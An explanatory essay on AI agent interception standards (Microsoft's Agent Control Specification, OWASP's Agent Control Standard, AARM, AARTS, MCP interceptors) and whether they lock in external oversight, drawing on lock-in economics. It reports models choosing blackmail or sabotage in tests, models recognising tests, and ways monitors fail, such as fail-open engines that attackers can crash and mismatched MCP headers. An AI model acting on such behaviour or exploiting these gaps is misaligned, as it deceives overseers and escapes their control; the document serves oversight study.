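# Whether interoperability standards lock in external interception as the model of AI oversight

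## Overseeing an AI agent from outside and from inside

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop, with tools that let it act on other systems, for example by querying a database, editing a file or sending an email. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent can change something in the world before anyone has read its output, and some changes, such as a sent email, cannot be undone. The people who build and use agents have two broad ways of catching bad actions early. External interception uses a program outside the model to inspect proposed actions and allow, change, delay or block them. Internal approaches work on the model itself, by shaping its behaviour in training or by reading its internal states.

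Shared standards for interception began to appear in 2026. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* and the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* from OWASP, a nonprofit software-security organisation, both define fixed points in an agent's loop at which outside software can examine what is about to happen and return a decision. Such standards make interception easier to install. The lock-in claim is that they might also make it the lasting approach to oversight and draw money and talent away from work on the AI model itself. This claim is hard to assess without knowing where in the loop each method acts.

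### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to summarise third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team. The example comes from Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, an open specification for checking agents' actions. For the mechanics there is a plain account by an OpenAI engineer, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent. The sales assistant would work in much the same way:

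1. The agent's software assembles a prompt. It contains the user's request, some standing instructions, and a list of the available tools with the parameters each one accepts.
2. The software sends the prompt to the model, which computes a response one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time.
3. The response is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here it is a request to run a certain query on the sales database.
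4. The software runs the query, using credentials that the user has delegated.
5. The software adds the sales figures to the prompt and calls the model again.

On the next pass, the response contains a request to the email tool, with recipients and a body. The software sends the email, adds the confirmation to the prompt and calls the model a third time. The model responds with a message telling the user that the report has been sent, which ends the turn. This turn needed two tool calls, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds.

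The model can act on a database or mail server only by producing structured text that other software carries out. A program placed between the proposed call and its execution can stop the call.

### Where interception acts

An interception hook is a defined point in the agent's loop where its software sends data to an outside program, called a policy engine, and waits for a decision. The obvious place for a hook is just before a tool runs, but Microsoft's specification also has hooks elsewhere, including before and after each model call.

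Errico describes a version of the sales task that goes wrong. The request is the same, but the agent has queried the customer table and now proposes an email to an outside partner with the subject line "Customer Data". The user is allowed to query databases and send email, so neither action breaks a rule on its own, but the combination is harmful. A policy engine that records the session can apply a rule such as "no email to outside addresses once the session has touched personal data" and block the email. In Errico's scheme, it can also change the action, suspend it until more information arrives, or refer it to a person.

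The case for putting the check here is that nothing upstream can be trusted. An attacker can plant instructions in the documents, web pages and tool results an agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Errico concludes that the model and the software around it "cannot be trusted as a security boundary". The proposed action, by contrast, is a concrete request in a known format, and it has to pass through a tool to have any effect, whatever model produced it. Errico also argues that nobody can inspect or verify the reasoning that leads from input to action. Researchers on the internal side are trying to make that possible.

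### Where internal approaches act

Training-time alignment happens before the loop starts, and its effect appears in the model call. If training has succeeded, the response never contains the email to the outside partner, so the policy engine has nothing to block.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 models from the AI company Anthropic sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests that gave them the opportunity. The team attributed this largely to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.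 The team then matched that result with one twenty-eighth of the data, using conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. They also found that training on scenarios close to the test suppressed the tested behaviour without reducing misalignment on separate measures, so a good score can hide a remaining problem.

Interpretability is applied during the model call, or in audits that replay model calls before release. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. The run-time tool that needs the least computation is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads activations to detect some property of what the model is processing. The simplest probes multiply the activations for each token by a set of learned weights, average the results over the whole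 text, and flag the text if the average passes a threshold. Probes add little computation because the model has already produced the activations.

Google uses such probes in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones were about as accurate as a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Error rates fell further when the probe passed its least certain 8% of cases to a language model. The probes did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. They screened what users typed, so a probe for the sales assistant would need a different target, perhaps signs that the model was following instructions planted in a document.

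Auditors can use slower tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates a model's activations into sentences. A second copy of the model turns an activation into text, a third tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and both are trained to make the rebuilt activation accurate. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the sentences showed signs 16% of the time that the model represented the situation as a test, although it never wrote this. In ordinary use, such signs appeared less than 1% of the time. Anthropic has used the method in audits before release, but warns that the sentences can be wrong and that the method takes too much computation to run over every token of a long transcript.

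All this work requires access that most users of a model lack. The developer, which trains the model, holds its weights (the numerical parameters set in training). The deployer, which puts the model or agent to work, usually just exchanges text with the developer's servers. It can install a policy engine but cannot attach a probe unless it runs a model whose weights are public. Developers can do both, and some do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model calls alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour, and in the same passage announces monitoring of all outside use of the model that involves tools.

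### Written reasoning, between the two

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. In the sales example, the chain of thought might include "no leadership list in the directory, so use the partner list". A monitor that read this would have grounds to stop the email before the model proposed it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads the model's reasoning and flags suspicious interactions, which developers can then block, replace or review. This is a form of interception, since a separate program reads text and returns a verdict. But the text is the model's working memory rather than an action, and in the standard transformer design a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through it. Developers who train reasoning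 models generally reward only the final result, so training shapes the reasoning indirectly, much as it shapes activations. The reasoning can therefore reveal an intention that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. Like activations at a single layer, however, it is an incomplete record.

Full access to the reasoning is also available only from inside. In Bolin's account, OpenAI's servers return a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that only the servers can decrypt. A hook in a deployer's software would therefore give the deployer only the summary, while OpenAI can read all of the reasoning.

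The developer's design choices also determine whether a model's written reasoning is worth reading. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions: the model must need written reasoning for hard tasks; the reasoning must be in readable language; it must reflect the model's actual computation; the monitor must catch harmful behaviour; and reading the reasoning must add something to watching actions alone. Some of these conditions have weakened recently. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Kahn (2026) reported that part of Astra's architecture uses a "looped" design, which lets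 a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

### What makes something a standard

An interoperability standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together. Microsoft complains that each framework for building agents has its own extension points, so a company using several has to rewrite the same policy for each. With a common hook format, a security team can write the rule about outside email once and use it in every framework.

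Standards differ in where they get their authority. European Union law uses the word "standard" only for a voluntary technical specification adopted by a recognised standardisation body. Engineers call this a formal or de jure standard. Electronic Design's *What’s The Difference Between De Jure And De Facto Standards?* (2012) explains that de facto standards arise through market and vendor forces. Many standards fall between the two. *Why Standardization Efforts Fail* reports that consortia, which are less formal than the national and international bodies, produce most specifications in information technology.

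*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways products become compatible: adopters converge on their own, negotiate in a standards organisation, follow a leader, or use converters that translate between rival formats. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification looks like an attempt to be the leader, while a community project backs OWASP's Agent Control Standard. Neither is a formal standard in the European sense, and for now their standing depends on how many people use them.

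### The lock-in claim

Economists call a technology locked in when switching would cost any single adopter more than they would gain, even if everyone would be better off with another technology. The usual explanation is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of earlier choices as well as on how good each technology is now.

People who write hook standards also worry about lock-in, but of another sort. Errico wanted to publish before the market consolidated around proprietary products, and Microsoft promises that a team can change agent frameworks without rewriting its policies. Both are trying to make it cheap to leave a vendor. The claim at issue here concerns the cost of leaving interception itself as the main way of overseeing agents, and a standard could lower the one cost while raising the other. Set out in full, the claim is a chain of five premises:

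1. The industry standardises interception hooks.
2. Wide adoption makes the hooks costly to leave.
3. Rules and budgets form around them.
4. Internal approaches lose investment as a result.
5. Oversight ends up worse than it could have been.

Each of these can fail separately. The industry may never settle on one format, or may settle on one that is easy to abandon because converters are simple to write. Regulators may require a result without specifying the method, so a deployer could comply some other way.

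Most of the dispute, though, is about the last two premises. The claim that internal work loses investment *as a result* is causal, and a fall in interpretability budgets would not establish it, since budgets fall for many reasons. The two kinds of work also may not compete for the same money. Deployers buy policy engines, while developers do much of the internal work and have their own reasons to want models that behave well. Interception might even make internal work more valuable, for instance if a policy engine could use a probe's score as evidence.

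The premise that oversight ends up worse requires a comparison with a world nobody can observe, in which oversight relied less on interception and more on internal methods. Someone could accept that the hooks spread, that rules became fixed around them and that interpretability lost funding, but still reject the conclusion because they think the lost research would not have produced anything reliable enough to use.

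## How a standard interception hook works

A hook can work across products only if an agent's software and a policy engine use the same rules for when a check happens, what data the engine receives and which answers it can return. The Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft announced on 2 June 2026, covers all three and includes a small worked example about email.

Microsoft calls the software that runs the agent's loop the host. Another program, the runtime, sits between the host and the policy engine. Older policy engines, such as Open Policy Agent, can answer authorisation questions about structured data. But Microsoft points out that they have no model of an agent's loop, so they have no rules for when to run, what information to collect or how the host should act on the answer. The runtime adds these. A deployer describes the checks in a file called a manifest. The same manifest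 should produce the same verdicts whether the host uses Python, Node.js, .NET or Rust.

### The eight hooks

Microsoft's name for a hook is an "intervention point". In roughly the order an agent reaches them, the eight are:

1. `agent_startup`: before a session begins, to check the agent's configuration.
2. `input`: when a user's request arrives, before the model receives it.
3. `pre_model_call`: when the host has assembled the full prompt, including the list of tools.
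4. `post_model_call`: when the model has responded but the host has not yet acted on the response.
5. `pre_tool_call`: when the host is about to run a tool.
6. `post_tool_call`: when the tool has returned a result, before that result enters the prompt.
7. `output`: before the final message goes to the user.
8. `agent_shutdown`: at the end of the session, for logging and audit.

The hooks around model and tool calls run on every call. The assistant that emailed the sales report called the model three times and used two tools, so a deployer with a policy at every hook would run 14 checks on that request. A manifest can use fewer hooks, and Microsoft's email example uses two.

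Microsoft's list of eight hooks is closed, so a deployer cannot add another. The list has no separate hook for when an agent saves notes for later sessions or starts other agents to help it. A policy can stop these steps before they happen only if the agent takes them through a tool.

### What the policy engine receives

At each hook, the host gives the runtime a snapshot of the session. The runtime arranges this into a standard message, the policy input, which has five main fields:

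| Field | What it holds | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| `intervention_point` | The hook that triggered the check | `pre_tool_call` |
| `policy_target` | The particular item to check | The email's recipient and body |
| `snapshot` | Everything the host has supplied, such as user roles, earlier tool calls and approvals | The proposed tool call |
| `tool` | The tool's name, clearance level and security labels | `send_email`, with "internal" clearance |
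| `annotations` | Evidence from other programs | Unused |

The runtime keeps no memory between checks, so the snapshot must include any session history a policy uses. For the earlier rule against emailing outsiders after accessing personal data to work, the host must label the customer query's result as personal data and include that label in every later snapshot. The policy can then compare the label with the email tool's clearance.

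An auditor with the same manifest, snapshot and annotations can therefore rerun a check and get the same verdict. But Microsoft's logs leave out prompts and tool arguments by default to protect private data, so the host would have to save the snapshots itself.

The `annotations` field holds outside evidence. According to the README for Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, a manifest can declare three types of annotator: a classifier, a language model or an endpoint, such as an outside web service. The runtime sends the annotator the relevant part of the policy input, stores the reply under the annotator's name, and then calls the policy engine. For example, a classifier might return a score of 0.93 for prompt injection, and a policy could deny any tool call that scores above 0.9.

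The documentation specifies where this score goes but not its scale or meaning, so a deployer who switches classifiers may have to rewrite the rule. A language model used as an annotator may also give different answers for identical emails. The promise of repeatable verdicts covers only the step after the annotators reply.

### From tool call to denial

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* builds a check for a tool called `send_email`. A short Python program stands in for the agent and tries to send three emails. The last is addressed to a partner at example.net, which the tutorial treats as an outside domain, and its body is just "Hello." The check runs as follows:

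1. The host receives the request to call `send_email`. Before running the tool, it sends the runtime a snapshot with the tool's name and arguments.
2. The runtime looks up `pre_tool_call` in the manifest. The entry gives the location of the arguments in the snapshot and the name of the policy to apply.
3. The runtime assembles the policy input and passes it to the policy engine.
4. The policy engine evaluates the rules. The default verdict is allow, but one rule returns deny if the hook is `pre_tool_call`, the tool is `send_email` and the recipient's address ends in "@example.net". This email meets all three conditions.
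5. The runtime returns deny to the host, with the reason `external_recipient_blocked`.
6. The host raises an error and never runs the tool, so no email goes out.

Of the other two emails, one tells a customer that their case is ready, and the host sends it unchanged. The other also contains a tracking token, so the policy returns a new body with the token redacted, and the host sends that version. After each of these emails, the runtime also checks the tool's result at `post_tool_call`.

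The rule is narrower than its reason code suggests. It blocks a single domain, so an email to any other outside address would get the default verdict and go out. It also doesn't check the tool's clearance level. A real deployer would probably allow only the company's own domains. The specification allows either rule, so a product's conformance to it is not evidence that the product's policies are good.

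### Verdicts and failures

At launch, the specification had four verdicts: allow, deny, warn and escalate. Warn lets the action proceed but records or displays a warning. Escalate sends the action to an approval system, and the host must block the action if no approval system exists. A verdict could also include instructions to redact something.

Microsoft has since built a modified version into its Agent Governance Toolkit, a larger package that also handles identity and sandboxing. This version replaces the redaction instructions with a fifth verdict, transform, which the tutorial uses to remove the tracking token. The launch post and the toolkit's documentation give the two versions the same number, 0.3.1-beta, even though a policy that returns transform may work with one and fail with the other. The toolkit version is a public preview, and Microsoft warns that details of the manifest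 may change before general release.

If the check breaks, the runtime returns deny, which engineers call failing closed. This happens when the manifest is malformed, when it points to data missing from the snapshot, when the call to the policy engine fails, or when a transform has an invalid target. Readers of the tutorial can test this by changing the manifest to look for the tool's name in the wrong place. The runtime then refuses the call and returns a reason code reserved for runtime errors.

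Failing closed does not help if the host never calls the runtime or ignores its answer, since only the host can block a tool. It may not help with missing context either. If the host leaves out the label for personal data, a policy like the tutorial's, which allows anything that no rule denies, would let the email through without an error.

### Other designs

Several other groups have published designs. Errico's AARM sets requirements for a complete oversight system but doesn't define a message format. *AARTS* (2026), a draft from the security company Gen Digital, sets out what makers of agent software and makers of security products should each provide. Agent Policy Specification's *What is APS?* describes a layer between an agent and its language model that can apply policies to messages, tool calls and responses. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the widely used standard for connecting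 AI models to tools and data, has a working group on what it calls interceptors.

Under the Agent Control Standard, which OWASP now hosts, a separate program called a Guardian Agent decides how to handle an agent's actions. The launch announcement, 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, lists its possible verdicts as allow, deny and modify. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, by Pillar Security, which contributed to version 0.1.0, adds asking about an action and deferring it. Besides hooks, the standard sends event records to existing logging systems and includes a live inventory of the agent's components, according to NHIMG's *Agent Control Standard v0.1.0 exposes the runtime governance gap*.

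| Design | Where it intercepts | What it can decide | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Control Specification (Microsoft) | Eight hooks, from startup to shutdown | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform | Public preview with working software |
| Agent Control Standard (OWASP) | Steps including input, tool calls, memory, code execution and sub-agents | Allow, deny, modify, ask, defer | Version 0.1.0 |
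| *AARTS* (Gen Digital) | 20 hooks, including plug-ins, memory and sub-agents | Allow, deny, ask | Draft 0.1, February 2026 |
| AARM (Errico) | Every action before it runs | Allow, deny, modify, step up, defer | Requirements, but no message format |
| Agent Policy Specification | Three points between agent and model | Still in design | Concept and design phase |
| Model Context Protocol interceptors | MCP operations, and possibly model calls | Pass or fail; transform | Proposal, still open in May 2026 |

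### Judging an action in context

AARM gives the fullest account of how a policy engine should use what it knows about a session. Errico sorts actions that need special handling into four categories, according to whether context can change the verdict:

- Forbidden actions, such as deleting a production database. The engine denies these without considering context, so an attacker cannot talk it round with a convincing story.
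- Actions that policy normally allows but context makes suspicious, such as the email of customer data to an outside partner. The engine denies these.
- Actions that policy normally denies but context justifies. An agent may delete database records if the user has asked it to "clean up my test data". The engine allows these or asks a person to confirm.
- Actions that the engine cannot yet judge, such as changing a password or key outside the usual maintenance hours when the user's request was vague. The engine defers these.

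The five possible decisions are allow, deny, modify, step up (wait for a person's approval) and defer (wait for more information). Microsoft has no equivalent of defer, and adding one would make the system much more complex. Under AARM, any later action that depends on a deferred one must also wait, while unrelated actions should continue. If too many actions are waiting, the engine denies new ones. By default, it also denies any deferred action that times out.

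All this requires a record of the session. AARM requires the oversight system to keep one that includes each action, its output and signals such as the sensitivity of the data. A deployer using Microsoft's runtime would have to build this record-keeping into the host.

One optional signal, semantic distance, measures how far an action has strayed from the user's request. A language tool called an embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For an original request *r*₀ and a current action *a*ₙ, the distance is:

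*d*(*r*₀, *a*ₙ) = 1 − cos(embed(*r*₀), embed(*a*ₙ))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a distance of 0 means a very close match. The distance is 0.72 in Errico's example of the email containing customer data. Errico leaves deployers to choose a threshold by testing known good and bad sequences of actions. One weakness of the measure is that sending a sales report to a competitor might score as very close to a request to email one to the leadership team, because both are about sales.

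### Where to put the hook

Errico describes four architectures for AARM, which differ in how much they can observe and how hard they are to bypass. One is a protocol gateway, a proxy between the agent and its tools. If the network sends all tool traffic through the gateway, the agent cannot avoid it. But the gateway has access only to requests and responses, not to the model's reasoning or the user's original request, unless the host passes these on. It also misses anything that does not use the protocol, such as a direct database connection.

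Code inside the agent's own software can read the user's request, the conversation, stored memories and any reasoning the software exposes. Errico calls this SDK instrumentation, and Microsoft's runtime is closest to it. But a bug or malicious code might call a tool by another route.

A monitor in the operating system's kernel is the hardest to bypass, but it works with low-level events such as opening a network connection, so it cannot detect that the agent is sending an email. Errico therefore says a kernel monitor cannot conform to AARM on its own.

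The remaining architecture is for hosted services such as ChatGPT, where the customer controls neither the code nor the network. The vendor's software would send each tool call to the customer's policy engine for a decision before running it. This works only if the vendor cooperates, and the customer has to trust that the vendor calls the hook every time.

AARTS adds hooks that Microsoft leaves out, including ones that run before an agent loads a plug-in, connects to an MCP server or writes to long-term memory. When an agent tries to start a sub-agent, the policy engine can restrict the sub-agent to a list of tools. AARTS also has hooks before and after compaction, when the host shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model. These let the engine influence what the model reads as well as check what it does. If the shortened version omits that the engine blocked an earlier action,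 for example, the engine can reject that version or add a reminder to the prompt.

A product can claim the lowest level of conformance with just two of these 20 hooks, one at the start of a session and one before a tool runs.

### When the policy engine is unavailable

The designs differ on what to do when the policy engine crashes or takes too long. AARTS requires hosts to fail open by default, which means the host allows the action and logs the failure, so that a fault in a security product doesn't interrupt the user's work. The draft acknowledges that an attacker who can crash or overload the engine then gets past all its protection, and it recommends failing closed where the threat is greater. AARM forbids any mode that skips policy evaluation.

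AARTS is similarly permissive when a host uses several policy engines. By default, it blocks an action only if every engine returns deny. A company that added a second engine for extra safety could end up with less protection than before, unless it changed this setting.

A deployer moving from Microsoft's specification to AARTS would have to do more than translate field names, because an outage that stops an agent under one design would leave it running unchecked under the other.

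### Changing MCP to suit intermediaries

MCP covers how an agent finds a tool, calls it and receives the result. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that MCP does not define a layer for deciding whether a particular call should go ahead. Two proposals would make it easier for outside software to intervene. One has been adopted, and the other was still under discussion in May 2026.

The adopted proposal is SEP-2243 (Specification Enhancement Proposal 2243), which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) site lists as final. An MCP request sent over the web carries its details in the message body. Proxies, load balancers and firewalls can easily read the headers, short labelled fields at the top of the message, but have to decrypt and parse the body to find out which tool the agent is calling. SEP-2243 requires the client, the software making the request, to copy the type of operation into a header called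 `Mcp-Method` and, for a tool call, the tool's name into `Mcp-Name`.

The maker of a tool can also mark some of its parameters for copying into headers. The proposal's example is a database tool with a `region` parameter. Once the region is in a header, a load balancer can send the request to the right data centre without reading the body.

Because the same information appears in both the header and the body, a malicious client could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body, so that a firewall approves one action and the server carries out another. Servers that read the body must therefore compare the two and reject any mismatch. Even then, the proposal forbids intermediaries from trusting header values in security-sensitive decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have influenced them.

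In the email example, headers would help only a little. A proxy could read the tool name `send_email` and block the tool altogether, but it would need the address to tell an outside recipient from a colleague. The proposal advises against putting personal data in headers, because other systems might log it.

SEP-2243 clearly changes the protocol to suit intermediaries. Clients have to do extra work, and the benefit goes largely to whoever runs the network. SEP-2243 acknowledges that some web frameworks will need more code, but argues that the gain for infrastructure is worth it. It is weaker evidence about AI oversight, because the reasons it gives are mostly routing, speed, rate limits and traffic monitoring. Still, it makes one kind of interception easier for everyone who uses the new version of MCP over the web.

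According to the interceptor working group's charter, dated 21 April 2026, the many existing proxies and gateways cannot work together, so each product needs a separate integration with each of the others. The charter proposes two types of interceptor. A validator inspects a message and returns a pass or a fail, and a mutator returns a changed version of the message.

*Interceptors for MCP* (Degiorgio and Chan, 2026) describes the order in which mutators and validators run. When data is leaving, mutators run first, one after another, and validators then check the data in its final form. When data arrives, validators run first, so they check it before anything else processes it. The paper's examples from Bloomberg, where both authors work, are often about quality more than safety. One validator rejects an answer if its citation does not exist, and one mutator adds a company's earnings dates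 to a user's question.

The proposal has changed since it began in November 2025 as SEP-1763, which the working group's charter listed as a draft. MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design record from the makers of an MCP proxy, reports that SEP-1763 closed the day after the charter's date and that a revised text, pull request 2624, replaced it. The pull request was still open on 1 May 2026. The original had a third type of interceptor for observing traffic. The revision instead gives validators and mutators an audit mode, in which they record what they would have done without doing it. The revision also has a setting for whether an interceptor should fail open.

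MCP Hangar decided to follow the new text before it was final, and accepted that it might have to adapt later. It had already built several of the features when it recorded this decision.

### What the messages leave out

A hook message can carry the user's request, the full prompt, the model's response, the proposed tool call, the tool's result, the identities and permissions involved, and the session history. All of this is available without looking inside the model.

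Microsoft's documentation for the policy input lists no field for activations or any other internal state of the model. It also lists no field for evidence about training, such as how often the model chose blackmail in tests or what an audit found before release. A deployer could keep its own list of approved models and write a policy based on it, but the message has no standard field for the evidence behind the list.

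AARTS has the same gap, despite much longer lists of fields. It describes the hook before a model call as the only point with "full visibility into everything influencing the agent's behavior". The data at that hook consists of the prompt and its parts, an optional token count and a recommended field for the model's name. The model's weights also influence its behaviour, but AARTS records nothing about them except the model's name. The draft explicitly excludes the model provider's safety measures from its scope.

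In AARM, an action consists of a tool, an operation, parameters, an identity, a session context and a time. Errico excludes poisoned training data and tampering with weights from the scope, treating them as problems to solve before deployment.

The repository for OWASP's Agent Control Standard explains "inspectable" as knowing which tools, models and capabilities an agent uses, which software version is running and who built it. Pillar Security lists the tool, its arguments, the identity and earlier turns as examples of what its hooks pass on. A proposed MCP validator receives the message it is checking.

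These omissions fit the designs' purpose, which is to work with any model, including those whose internal states the deployer cannot access. Errico also assumes from the start that the model may already be compromised. The designs do leave room for other evidence. Microsoft's `snapshot` and `annotations` fields can hold almost anything, so a deployer with access to a model's weights could add the score from an activation probe. But the deployer would have to invent the score's name and scale, and a policy that relied on them would need changes to work elsewhere. Errico lists the "integration of model interpretability with policy evaluation" as a direction for future research.

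## How a standard becomes hard to leave

Nothing in the hook designs forces a deployer to keep using them. Under Microsoft's specification, a deployer can drop a check by editing the manifest, or drop all of them by removing the runtime from the host. If leaving becomes hard, it will be because other people have come to depend on the hooks or because the alternatives have fallen behind. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often markets get stuck this way. Most of their examples are machines such as typewriters, video recorders and cars.

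### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

The best-known model of lock-in comes from a 1989 article by W. Brian Arthur. According to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, the article has more than 13,000 citations and showed that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions. Arthur developed an earlier version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

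Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each chooses one technology and keeps it. R adopters have a natural preference for A and S adopters for B. Both types also get more from a technology that many people have already adopted, for instance because its makers have learned from those users and improved it. The payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
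|---|---|---|
| R adopter | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S adopter | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r and s are the amounts each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. The other terms are the natural preferences, so a_R is greater than b_R and b_S is greater than a_S.

An S adopter gives up B when A pays more:

a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B

Moving the preferences to one side and the adopters to the other gives:

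s(n_A − n_B) > b_S − a_S

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

Suppose that A is interception, B is internal methods, and an S organisation would get a value of 5 from A and 8 from B if nobody else had adopted either. If each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.1 to its value, the critical lead for A is (8 − 5)/0.1 = 30 adopters. The S organisation is indifferent when A is exactly 30 ahead and chooses A when it is 31 ahead. R organisations prefer A anyway, so from that point everyone chooses A and the lead can only grow.

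Arthur assumes that R and S adopters are equally common and arrive in random order, so the lead rises and falls at random. If the R organisations' preferences mirror the S organisations', each technology has an even chance of winning. The market locks in after an average of 961 adopters, provided that adopters choose their favourite when the two payoffs are equal. The payoffs in the table are not enough to predict the winner, because it also depends on who happens to arrive early.

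In Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns, the role of chance shrinks quickly as one type of organisation becomes more common. If 55% of organisations naturally preferred A, it would win about 99.8% of the time. Most deployers cannot access a model's weights, so they probably naturally prefer interception. If interception comes to dominate, chance may have had little to do with it.

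The winning technology can also be the worse one. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, discusses an example from Arthur's 1989 article in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B. B's payoff grows faster with adoption, and B is better once more than 30 people have adopted it. But nobody wants to be the first to accept 4 instead of 10, so everyone chooses A.

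Arthur argues that the timing of a subsidy matters. In the worked example, an S organisation that arrives when A is 31 ahead prefers A by only 0.1, so a small subsidy for B would lead it to choose B. When A is 100 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 7. A subsidy large enough to work that late could also move the whole market to B, so a government that wanted to keep both technologies in use would have trouble setting the right amount.

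Lock-in is not inevitable even in Arthur's framework. The two technologies can share the market if the benefit from extra adopters eventually runs out. That could easily happen with hooks, since the ten-thousandth company to install them probably adds very little to their value for the next one.

### Typewriters and the cost of moving first

In Arthur's model, adopters never switch after they choose. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes a real market in which people could have switched but mostly didn't.

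Christopher Sholes developed something close to the QWERTY layout by trial and error while trying to keep the typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. E. Remington and Sons took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and other makers were finding ways to build typewriters without typebars. Some sold a more sensible keyboard, the Ideal, whose home row contained ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

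David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the Remington layout from the beginning. It created three conditions for lock-in:

- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter was worth more to an employer who could find typists trained on its keyboard, and the training was worth more if many employers had such machines.
- Economies of scale: the more people used QWERTY, the cheaper the whole system of machines, typists and typing schools became for each user.
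- Quasi-irreversible investment: a typist who had learned one layout could not cheaply learn another.

Manufacturers, by contrast, could change their keyboards at little cost, so they adapted the machines to the typists. The software for interception hooks may also be the easy part to change. The typists' counterparts would be the people who have learned to write policies, investigate blocked actions and audit the records.

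Farrell and Saloner (1986) show in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that when users can only move to a new standard gradually, the first to switch bear a disproportionate share of the burden of incompatibility. The result can be "excess inertia", in which users stay with the old standard even though everyone would gain from changing.

The earlier numbers can illustrate this if the payoff now depends on how many others currently use the same technology. Suppose 101 S organisations all use A. Each gets 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15. If they all moved to B, each would get 18. But an organisation that moved alone would get only 8, and it would gain by moving only after more than 35 others had moved. Without some way to coordinate, they could all stay at 15 indefinitely.

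Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite problem, excess momentum. Users who switch don't consider the loss to those they leave behind, so a market can abandon an old standard too readily. A large installed base therefore does not guarantee that a standard will last.

### The dispute over the evidence

David called QWERTY "the wrong system", and his argument depends on a better one having existed. The usual candidate is the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which apparently showed that the Dvorak keyboard's extra speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their return to full-time work.

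Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. They retold their account for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). A Navy report they tracked down describes 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours and went from 32 words per minute to 56, a gain of 75%. Another 18 had further training on QWERTY and gained 28%.

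The comparison was unfair. The report does not explain how the Navy chose either group. It used the first and last test scores to measure the Dvorak group's progress, but averaged the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which raised that group's starting speed and lowered its final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured gain almost in half. They also cite a report that Dvorak, who owned the patent and was then a Navy officer, had run the experiment.

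This refutes the ten-day claim, but it doesn't show that the keyboards are equally good, since a bad experiment in favour of Dvorak is not evidence against it. QWERTY may also have been a good choice when Sholes made it. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout was about as close to optimal as the designers' resources allowed, but that it solved a temporary problem. Arthur thinks lock-in most often happens when people adopt a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, too much has been built around it for them to switch easily. The same could happen with interception if deployers adopted it because they had no access to models' internal states and later gained that access.

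Liebowitz and Margolis use video recorders to show that an early lead can disappear. Sony introduced its Betamax format in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette that held more tape. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours, when Betamax could record for only two. VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months, and by 1983 Betamax's share of the world market was down to 12%. Reviewers found little difference in picture quality and buyers wanted the longer recording time, though people had often told this story as a case of the better format losing.

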